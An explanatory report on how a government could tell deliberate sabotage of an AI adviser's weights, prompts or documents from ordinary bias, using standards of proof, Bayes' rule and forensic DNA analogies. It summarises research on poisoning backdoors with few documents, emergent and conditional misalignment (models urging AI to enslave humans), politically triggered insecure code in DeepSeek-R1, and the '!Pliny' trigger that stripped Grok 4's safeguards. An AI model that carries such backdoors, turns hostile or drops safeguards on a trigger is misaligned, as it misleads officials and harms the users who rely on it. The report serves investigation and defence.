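# Standards of proof for attributing skewed AI advice to deliberate sabotage

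## Skewed AI advice, deliberate sabotage and standards of proof

Governments have begun to use language models, computer programs that take in text and produce more text to follow it, to summarise, draft and advise. The advice may turn out to be skewed, for example towards one bidder for a contract or towards giving ground in a particular dispute. The skew may have an innocent cause, or someone may have introduced it deliberately. How much evidence a government needs to decide between these explanations depends on what it means to do next, since a false public accusation does far more harm than a needless second opinion.

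Defence bodies already use these tools. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, the US defence department's internal AI platform, on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million of the department's people have used the platform, and that the department offers its version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. That version handles unclassified paperwork, which is quite different from advice in a crisis. In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026), Thomas found that Britain's Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce. Under that arrangement, a skew that shows only across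 many answers would be easy to miss.

### How a language model produces advice

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training sets these numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on examples of ideal responses. Finally, they use human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. After that, the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model again.

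The answer an official gets from a model depends on the text added to the question as well as on the model's weights. The developer or the ministry usually places a system prompt before the question, with standing instructions about the model's role and manner. Many systems also search documents and add the relevant passages to the question. GenAI.mil has a feature of this kind, which ties answers to stored Google search results. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions service members who worry that those results could corrupt the output.

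The last factor is chance. The model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The ministry should" the model gives "accept" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 30%. The same question asked twice can then produce opposite advice, even though nobody has changed anything.

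Advice can become skewed through a model's weights, its system prompt or the documents it reads, and an attacker can use any of these routes. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control: part of the training data, the weights themselves, the documents the model reads while in use, or only the questions put to it. All of these attacks are realistic. Publishers of training data often distribute it as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. An attacker can also use documents, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and a sentence planted in a report can act as an instruction.

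Before the product reaches the ministry, one organisation may have gathered the data, another trained the model and a third built the application. "Supplier" means any company that trained, adapted or delivered the model, and a single system can have more than one.

### Skew, ordinary bias and sabotage

Advice is skewed if it leans in one direction more often than a stated comparison set of answers does, whatever the cause. For example, if a model recommends concession in 75% of its answers, its advice is skewed relative to a comparison set where 40% of answers recommend it, but not relative to one where 75% do. Skewed advice can still be correct, because one dispute may call for concession more often than others do if the other side is stronger or has the better claim.

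Ordinary bias is a skew that comes from training data, training method or design, without anyone intending harm. A model trained on far more of one country's newspapers than its neighbour's may adopt the first country's view of their border. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, skews advice in response to how a question is asked. An official who fears escalation may get cautious answers by phrasing every question in a way that invites them.

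Sabotage is a change that anyone makes on purpose so that the model gives harmful or misleading advice. The saboteur could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee of the supplier or an official inside the ministry. The change need not be subtle, and a doctored system prompt would count. Security researchers worry most about backdoors, which are behaviours implanted in a model that appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word, topic or situation. Vassilev and colleagues note that a good trigger is rare in normal use, so the model performs well and arouses no suspicion the rest of the time. They also cite experiments in which backdoors survived later training, including safety training. Adapting a bought-in model to a ministry's needs therefore does not necessarily remove a backdoor.

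Sabotage differs from ordinary bias in being intentional, and an answer alone doesn't reveal intent. If a model favors one side because its training data contained too many articles from that side, the bias may look the same whether the articles accumulated on their own or an attacker planted them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise without an attacker from their taxonomy, which is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks. An investigator still has to consider these flaws because they are the main rival explanation for skewed advice. Even a firm finding of sabotage doesn't settle attribution, the question of who is responsible.

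### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is the level of certainty that a decision-maker must reach before taking a stated action. In *Addington v. Texas*, a US Supreme Court case about confining a man to a mental hospital, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained that such a standard divides the risk of error between the two sides and shows how much importance society attaches to the decision. The lowest of the three levels he described applies to ordinary disputes over money. The claimant need only show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, and the parties share the risk of a mistake about equally. The highest level applies to criminal trials, where the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and so takes on almost all of that risk.

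Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts have required it for deportation, and in *Addington* the Supreme Court required it for involuntary civil commitment. It is also typical in civil cases that allege fraud. Burger observed that some jurisdictions use it there to reduce the risk of wrongly tarnishing the defendant's reputation. A company wrongly accused of sabotaging its own product would suffer similar harm to its reputation.

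The standard of proof is how strongly a claim must be proved. It is separate from the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a disputed claim and normally falls on whoever makes it. Lawyers often conflate the two (Burger himself writes "burden" when he means the standard), but the difference matters. Under the usual rule, a ministry that alleges sabotage must prove it, and the supplier does not have to prove that its model is free of sabotage.

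Scholars disagree about whether these phrases correspond to numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) collects the thresholds that theorists have proposed, but notes that those who would treat proof as probability remain a minority among legal scholars. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 American judges at training conferences translated the standards into percentages.

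| Standard | Threshold proposed by theorists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Judges' average in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | above 50% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing | about 75–80% | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | above 95% | 90.1% |

The averages are close to the theory except for the highest standard. The gap there matters more than it may seem to, because someone who acts at exactly 90% should expect to be wrong one time in ten, compared with one time in twenty at 95%. The judges were a convenience sample and answered in steps of five points, so the decimals in the averages mean little. They also disagreed, most of all about the middle standard. McCauliff, who had earlier surveyed the US federal judges, concluded that the standards were ambiguous enough to confuse the people they were meant to help.

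Some judges object to putting numbers on standards of proof. In 2004 an appeal court in Washington, D.C., overturned a finding of robbery partly because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and the dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt a search for fool's gold. Philosophers have a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard and nothing shows which one held back. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict him on that figure alone, since it applies equally to the innocent man. A ministry would be in a similar position if it called a model sabotaged only because most models with that kind of lean had been. Numbers are still useful for checking whether a chain of reasoning supports the confidence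 people place in it, and the illustrative case below uses them for that purpose.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The tool for that check is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of its rival. The prior is the probability given to an explanation before weighing the evidence in the case. It often comes from a base rate, which is how common such things are in general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. The posterior is the probability of the explanation after weighing the evidence.

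The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of blood found at a crime scene. Before any test, the chance that the defendant left it is 1%, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A test then shows that the defendant's blood matches. A match is practically certain if the blood is his and has a 5% chance of happening by coincidence if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

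The match raised the probability that the defendant was the source from 1% to 17%. Many people expect 95%, because a coincidental match has a probability of only 5%. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match. The result is well below 95% because the prior probability was so low. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same match would have raised the probability to only about 2%.

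A finding that is equally probable under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however striking it looks. Odds convert into a probability only when the two explanations cover every possibility, as they did in the blood example, where the defendant either left the blood or did not. Sabotage and ordinary bias do not cover every possibility, because the advice might instead reflect sycophancy or chance, or it might be sound.

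### The invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. During a dispute with another country, defence ministry officials ask an adviser model four questions in each of three crisis sessions. The ministry has a log of all 12 questions and answers. Nine of the answers (75%) advise concession. On matched questions about other countries, the same model advises concession 40% of the time, a rate that would be expected to produce about five concessions in 12 answers. The advice is therefore skewed by the definition above. Someone in the ministry suspects a backdoor triggered by the country's name.

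Sabotage may be rare, in which case its prior probability is low, as in the blood test, and evidence that would settle an evenly balanced question may still leave sabotage improbable. The ministry has a harder problem than the court in one respect, because nobody has a reliable count of sabotaged advisers from which to estimate the prior.

Twelve answers are also a small sample. If two of the nine had gone the other way, the count would be seven, or 58%, and perhaps nobody would have remarked on it. A small sample has low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect is real, so it can miss a true lean as easily as it can suggest a false one. The 12 answers may also not be independent evidence. Within a session, the model may have access to its earlier answers when it writes the next, and one early recommendation to concede can influence the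 later ones.

Finally, a model may give different answers to the same question, and the log records only one of the answers it could have given. Investigators can put a logged question to the same model again, under conditions as close to the original as possible, but this replay also produces only one of the possible answers. If the logged answer advises a concession and the replay advises standing firm, the difference may be due to chance, not to someone altering the model in the meantime. Chance may also explain a replay that advises concession again.

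## Breaking an accusation of sabotage into separate claims

The official who suspects a backdoor in the adviser model would probably say simply that someone sabotaged it. That accusation contains five claims:

1. The advice is skewed.
2. The skew depends on a condition, in this case the country's name.
3. The skew comes from the model, and not from the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the software that runs the model.
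4. Someone put it there on purpose.
5. A particular person, company or state did it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Counting the answers that advise concession can show a skew, but showing that the skew depends on the country's name requires an experiment in which only the name changes. To show that the skew comes from the model, an investigator has to run the model without the ministry's system prompt and documents, on software known to work properly. Evidence of intent may have to come from outside the model, for example from training records or from messages between the people involved. Naming a culprit also requires evidence of who had access.

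Some sabotage would not involve all five. A model trained to recommend concession in every dispute needs no trigger, and an official who doctors the system prompt can skew the advice without changing the weights. But the ministry suspects a backdoor, which requires both a trigger and a change to the model. If the skew came from the system prompt instead, there might still be a saboteur, but the ministry would have to look among different people.

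Doubts about the separate claims also add up. Suppose the ministry is 90% sure of the skew, and 90% sure of each later claim if all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Officials could be confident at every step and still have an accusation that is only a little more likely to be right than wrong.

### The hierarchy of propositions

Forensic scientists have a similar problem with DNA. In 1998 Cook, Evett and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of propositions, which sorts the questions in a criminal case by how far they go beyond the laboratory result. Gill, Hicks and colleagues, in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics* (2020), describe four levels:

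- Sub-source: whose DNA is this?
- Source: whose blood, semen or other material is this?
- Activity: what happened? For example, did the defendant stab the victim, or did he only meet her the day before?
- Offence: did the defendant commit the crime? The answer may depend on intent and on legal definitions.

The main rule is that the strength of evidence at one level does not carry over to a higher level. A DNA profile may be a billion times more probable if the DNA came from the defendant than if it came from a stranger. That likelihood ratio concerns whose DNA it is, and the court may learn very little from it about how the DNA got there.

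Sometimes the figure does carry over. *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence* (Jackson, 2013) gives one example where it does and one where it doesn't. In the first, everyone agrees that a rapist left the semen on a swab, and the defendant says he never met the victim. The only open question is whose semen it is, so the likelihood ratio of a billion applies to guilt as well. In the second, someone left a worn scarf with a small bloodstain at a burglary, and the DNA matches a suspect who often shared clothes with other people. The match is just as strong as evidence that the DNA is his, but much weaker as evidence that he was the burglar, because someone else could have worn the scarf. Disputes over AI models are usually closer to the scarf case, because the parties will rarely have agreed on the claims linking the evidence to sabotage.

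British police and prosecutors made the mistake that the rule is meant to prevent. In October 2011 they charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester solely on the evidence of a partial DNA profile. Rennison (2012) investigated the case as Forensic Science Regulator in *Report into the circumstances of a complaint*. The laboratory had put the chance of such a match with an unrelated person at about one in a billion and reported "strong scientific support" for the view that Scott had had sexual intercourse with the victim. The DNA was Scott's, but it came from saliva in an unrelated case. A technician had wrongly re-used a plastic tray that still contained traces of it. The one-in-a-billion figure was the chance of a coincidental match and took no account of contamination.

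Scott's phone had been in Plymouth a few hours after the attack, and the detective leading the case pressed for more tests. The laboratory retested the same contaminated extract and found Scott's DNA again. The profile disappeared only when the laboratory went back to the original swabs, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 2012. A ministry could make a similar mistake by asking the model the same questions again with the same system prompt and documents. If the answers were still skewed, that would confirm the skew but not show where it came from.

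Moving up a level usually takes a different kind of evidence. Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026), in *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, modelled an experiment on a murder case in which police found DNA on a knife sheath. They compared how much DNA a person leaves on the sheath by touching it and by shaking hands with someone else who then touches it. Direct contact left significantly more. Once the profile has shown whose DNA it is, the amount helps to show how it got there.

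Laboratory evidence often cannot establish intent. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) notes that biological results give no information about consent, premeditation or intent. It also advises scientists to state the disputed issue clearly rather than force every question into one of the standard levels. The five claims about the adviser model follow that advice. Like the DNA levels, they move from an observation to an act and then to a person's responsibility, though the two sets do not correspond one to one.

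Some forensic scientists prefer to report only whose DNA they found, because they think any opinion about how it got there is too speculative. Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, reply that courts will then decide how it got there without help, and may get it wrong. Similarly, if an engineer told a minister only that a model's advice was skewed, the minister might wrongly infer that the skew was deliberate. Gill and colleagues suggest stating in the DNA report that it gives no information about the actions that left the DNA. An engineer could likewise state in a technical report on a skewed model that they have not examined intent.

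### Innocent causes and their predictions

An investigator needs to compare sabotage with specific alternatives. Gill and colleagues caution against vague propositions built on the word "not", because knowing only that something did not happen isn't enough to say how probable a finding would be. "The model was not sabotaged" is vague in this way because it covers sycophancy, biased training data, accidental triggers and faulty software, which lead to different results.

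The investigator can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. They have to ask the model each version of a question many times, because a single answer may differ by chance. The last column of the table shows where another cause would produce the same result.

| What the investigator changes | Innocent cause under test | Expected result if that is the cause | Other causes with the same expected result |
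|---|---|---|---|
| The view that the user expresses | Sycophancy | The advice follows the user's view | A backdoor triggered by the words that express the view |
| The country's name, with the facts unchanged | Bias about that country in the training data | The skew shrinks or disappears | A backdoor triggered by the name; slanted documents that the system retrieves only for that country |
| The exact wording, with the meaning unchanged | A narrow trigger that arose by accident | The skew appears with some wordings only | A backdoor triggered by a phrase |
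| The model, with the same questions, system prompt and documents | Bias in data that several suppliers use | A rival supplier's model has the same skew | A slanted system prompt or document; web pages that an attacker planted and both suppliers used; a dispute in which concession is good advice |
| The version of the model or the server | A software fault | The skew disappears on another version or server | A backdoor in one version only; a bias that one round of training introduced |

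The ministry's officials would probably start by replacing the country's name, which is the weakest of these tests. If the skew then disappeared, the result would fit both a backdoor triggered by the name and ordinary bias about the country, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations would be close to 1. The result would count against sycophancy and a general software fault, but it would barely help to distinguish sabotage from ordinary bias, its main rival. It would be more informative if the skew remained under every other name, because that would be strong evidence against a backdoor triggered by the original name.

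Ordinary training can also make a model's bias depend on a particular phrase, so finding such a dependence by changing the wording does not prove that there is a backdoor. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied the later stages of training, in which developers combine many datasets that each teach a particular behaviour. If the examples in one dataset share a format or a turn of phrase, the model may connect that incidental feature with the behaviour. They found unintended behaviours of this general kind in models from the Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini families. Some models rejected true facts when a question used a particular format. Murray and colleagues also built a tool that traces such failures to specific training data, but an outside investigator could use it only with access to that data, which a supplier may not give.

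Comparing a model with its rivals can help to distinguish a backdoor from bias. Suppliers train on much of the same public text, so a bias in that text may appear in several of their models, whereas tampering with one supplier's weights would affect only that supplier's model. The test is far from conclusive, because a supplier may also have biased data that nobody else uses. If a skew disappears when the prompt names another country, persists when the prompt is reworded and is absent from rival models, it could come from either a backdoor triggered by the topic or a bias peculiar to one supplier. Some backdoors may even be indistinguishable from features that arise naturally in training.

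### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's public study *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows how much tests of this kind can establish about a real model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

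The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a client, a place or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These details had nothing to do with the tasks. The researchers sent every combination to the model five times, which produced 30,250 answers. A second language model then rated the security of the code on a five-point scale. On a sample of 85 answers that a human had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

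With no added details, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Adding to the system prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the rate to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

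The Tibet figure is weaker evidence on its own than the headline suggests. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, about 48 of those were vulnerable. If all the answers are independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But with 120 altered prompts to compare with the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% test even if none had any effect, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single figure, because the terms CrowdStrike names belong to a group it had reason to suspect in advance, and because a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects.

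CrowdStrike also made a good case that the behaviour came from the model. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so the researchers could run the model themselves, without any filters the company might add to its own app. They wrote the system prompts, so they could rule out hidden instructions in them. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its intermediate reasoning. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

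CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess why the security of the code varied, but considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to produce insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to comply might have led the model to associate certain names with bad qualities, possibly producing insecure code as a side effect. If so, DeepSeek may have intended the refusals but not the security flaws, and evidence that it intended one would not establish that it intended the other. Knowing which company trained the model also does not establish whether anyone meant the code to be unsafe.

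### Emergent misalignment

The side effect CrowdStrike had in mind is called emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as by deceiving users or giving them harmful advice. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code, but it also began to give violent advice and assert that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained nothing of the sort. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the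 time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but had the user ask for it openly, for instance to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so they suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Giving someone flawed code without warning is a hostile act, and a model trained to do so may learn a more general hostility.

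Other models and training data produce the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict where it would appear. Bad advice on only some subjects is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose those subjects.

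The closest parallel to a backdoor comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. In the main version, 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, for example, the reply was harmless, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the replies were misaligned. A question about making quick money drew no misaligned replies in its usual form, but 4.3% were misaligned when it mentioned the maritime industry.

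The researchers chose the poisoned recipes, but they did not train the model to give bad advice about boredom or money. The link with the sea arose during training. They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, and less than 0.4% of the time without that instruction. A supplier that tested only ordinary questions could miss the problem.

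These experiments make CrowdStrike's explanation plausible but don't confirm it. They used examples that were harmful in themselves, and nobody has shown that training a model to follow political rules makes its code less secure when certain names appear. The experiments do show that a behaviour can have a trigger nobody designed. They don't rule out sabotage, because Dubiński and colleagues note that harmful examples could enter real training data by accident or through deliberate poisoning.

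A supplier could also pass on the problem without noticing it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A supplier that trained one model on another's output could deliver a harmful product even after checking the data in good faith.

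### The five claims in the invented case

The ministry's log, in which nine of the 12 answers advise concession, bears only on the claim that the advice is skewed.

The log contains no two questions that differ only in the country's name, so it cannot show whether the skew depends on the name. The comparison questions concern other countries, but the crisis sessions may also differ from them in other ways that affect the answers. The officials may have revealed that they feared escalation, the system may have retrieved documents about this particular dispute, and the model's context may have included its own earlier answers.

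The ministry also cannot tell from the log whether the skew comes from the model, because it has not yet tried the same questions without the system prompt and documents. The 12 answers provide no evidence about intent or who might be responsible.

Suppose the ministry now repeats the questions many times under other countries' names, changing nothing else, and the rate of concession falls from 75% to 40%. Officials could then tell the minister that the advice depends on which country the question names, but not yet that anyone had arranged this, because ordinary bias could produce the same result.

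## Estimating how common sabotage and ordinary bias are

To judge whether ordinary bias or sabotage skewed a model's advice, the ministry needs to know how often each makes advice depend on a country's name.

### Choosing a reference class

To base its prior on how common sabotage is, the ministry has to choose a set of similar cases, which statisticians call the reference class. Several are possible, and they may give very different answers:

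- All language models in use. Backdoors may be very rare in this class, but most of these models have given nobody a reason to complain.
- Models from the same supplier. This takes account of the supplier's security and of the government it answers to, but one supplier has released too few models to give a useful rate.
- Models that an adversary could have reached. Weights that a ministry downloaded from an unknown account belong here, and so does a model whose supplier has had intruders in its systems.
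- Skews that someone has already flagged as suspicious.

The ministry wants to know whether the skew it flagged is deliberate, so the closest reference class is flagged skews. To get a prior from that class, it has to estimate how many flagged skews come from sabotage and how many from innocent causes. For example, if sabotage caused a flagged skew in one of 5,000 hypothetical advisers like the ministry's, and innocent causes did so in 1,000 others, then 1 in 1,001 flagged skews would be deliberate, or about 1 in 1,000.

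The result depends on innocent skews as much as on sabotage. If innocent causes had produced only ten flagged skews, one in 11 would be deliberate, even though sabotage was no more common. Information about the supplier and about who had access may still justify raising or lowering the estimated number of sabotaged advisers. But a ministry that starts from flagged skews has already accounted for an official's suspicion and shouldn't count it again as evidence.

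### Ordinary bias in foreign-policy advice

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measured how seven models' foreign-policy advice varies from country to country. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data. They wrote 400 scenarios with the countries left blank, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Filling in different countries gave 66,473 questions, each with two or three courses of action to choose from.

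In the escalation scenarios with two options, three of the seven models advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Some scenarios suited only certain countries, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the scenarios shared by all five countries. The results were mostly the same.

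The models also differed from one another, though only the differences on escalation were statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B chose force much more often than Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same company, so an investigator cannot predict which way a model will lean from its supplier alone. Responses also depended on the options offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to refrain from it, but mostly chose to threaten force when the researchers added that option.

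Those models date from 2024. Some of the same researchers tested eight newer ones on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts and gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised one of nine nuclear-armed states and chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, almost always a threat, in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers.

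The advice also depended on which state received it. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average share across the eight models was 10% for the United States, 19.9% for Pakistan and 31.1% for North Korea. The differences between states were statistically significant for every model. The evidence here doesn't support blaming a supplier's nationality for such results, because the models that chose nuclear options most often (GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and least often (ERNIE) are all Chinese.

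States have different nuclear doctrines, so Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences in advice between states bias. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Some skews may therefore come from facts a good adviser should know.

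There is also no agreed level at which a skew becomes unacceptable. The nuclear benchmark has no human expert answers for comparison. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which looked for regional bias in simulated military decisions, also offers no baseline for acceptable behaviour and describes its findings as initial.

### Conditions that resemble triggers

Some of the largest shifts come from conditions, such as the language of the prompt, that an investigator could mistake for a backdoor's trigger. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise an imaginary nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt presented the task as an academic game and included the detail that the country's leaders expected to win. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet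 4.6 advised a nuclear launch in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five of the other models advised a launch in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt about a game it was already winning, and varied only the language it had to reason in. The model advised a launch 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons associates them more strongly with their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check. An investigator unaware of this explanation might conclude that someone had implanted a backdoor triggered by Japanese.

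A deadline can have a similar effect. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. He scored their moves on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest score in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

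Most of this research measures escalation, whereas the ministry's adviser leans towards concession. *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) measured concession too. Six models each played one party to an invented maritime dispute, in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. After correction for multiple tests, Llama 4's statements were significantly more threatening in Turkish than in English, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were significantly less so. No model differed significantly between the languages in how much it conceded. But ten games per language can detect only large effects, and another language model did the scoring, so this is weak evidence that language doesn't affect concession.

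The ministry's model advises concession 40% of the time on other countries, so conceding is part of its normal behaviour, and only the 35-percentage-point rise to 75% needs explaining. The 75% rate therefore does not prove tampering, even though no model in Payne's simulations ever made a concession when eight of the available moves were concessions or forms of surrender. The size of the rise does not by itself suggest that anyone caused it deliberately. It is larger than the average gap of 21 points between North Korea and the United States in the nuclear benchmark, but much smaller than the 76 points that separated English from Japanese in one of Touchent's scenarios.

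These researchers did not check their models for sabotage, so the skews they measured are of unknown origin. Sabotage is still an unlikely explanation for most of them. All seven models in the 2025 benchmark and all eight in the 2026 one gave advice that varied with the country, and attackers would have had to tamper with the products of nearly every major supplier to cause that. Such variation is more likely to be normal. An official who looks hard enough for a skew about a particular country will often find one, which is why the hypothetical count above includes so many innocent skews.

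### Making a backdoor

Backdoors are possible. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data an attacker would need to control to create one. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

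The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Previous research had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the percentage. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

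These results show that an attacker does not need to control much data, but not how often anyone tries. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours: producing gibberish, complying with harmful requests, and a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Advice that tilts towards concession in disputes with one country is subtler, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. The closest parallel to such advice is an earlier experiment they cite, in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words as negative.

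A supplier's later training might also remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training. But backdoors in other experiments survived safety training.

### Backdoors in models in use

A downloaded model can contain malicious code without containing a backdoor of the kind the ministry suspects. Some file formats for weights can also hold ordinary software, which lets an attacker run a program on the computer of anyone who opens the file. The program might steal passwords and leave the model's answers unchanged. Security tools can look for this code, but a behaviour trained into the weights involves no such code. It comes from the same kind of numbers that produce the model's other behaviour. A count of infected model files therefore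 does not show how often someone has trained a model to give slanted advice.

A few triggers have been reported in the weights of models that people use. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes one in xAI's Grok 4. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. Grok 4's training data included posts from the social network X full of these prompts, so typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee says this was not an intentional attack. The case shows that public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model.

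In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that Pliny deliberately placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this let users get around the model's safeguards. The report seems to conflict with Banerjee's account of Grok 4, where he says he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. The DeepSeek case therefore needs independent confirmation before anyone counts it. Even if the report is accurate, the backdoor removed safeguards and did not slant the model's advice.

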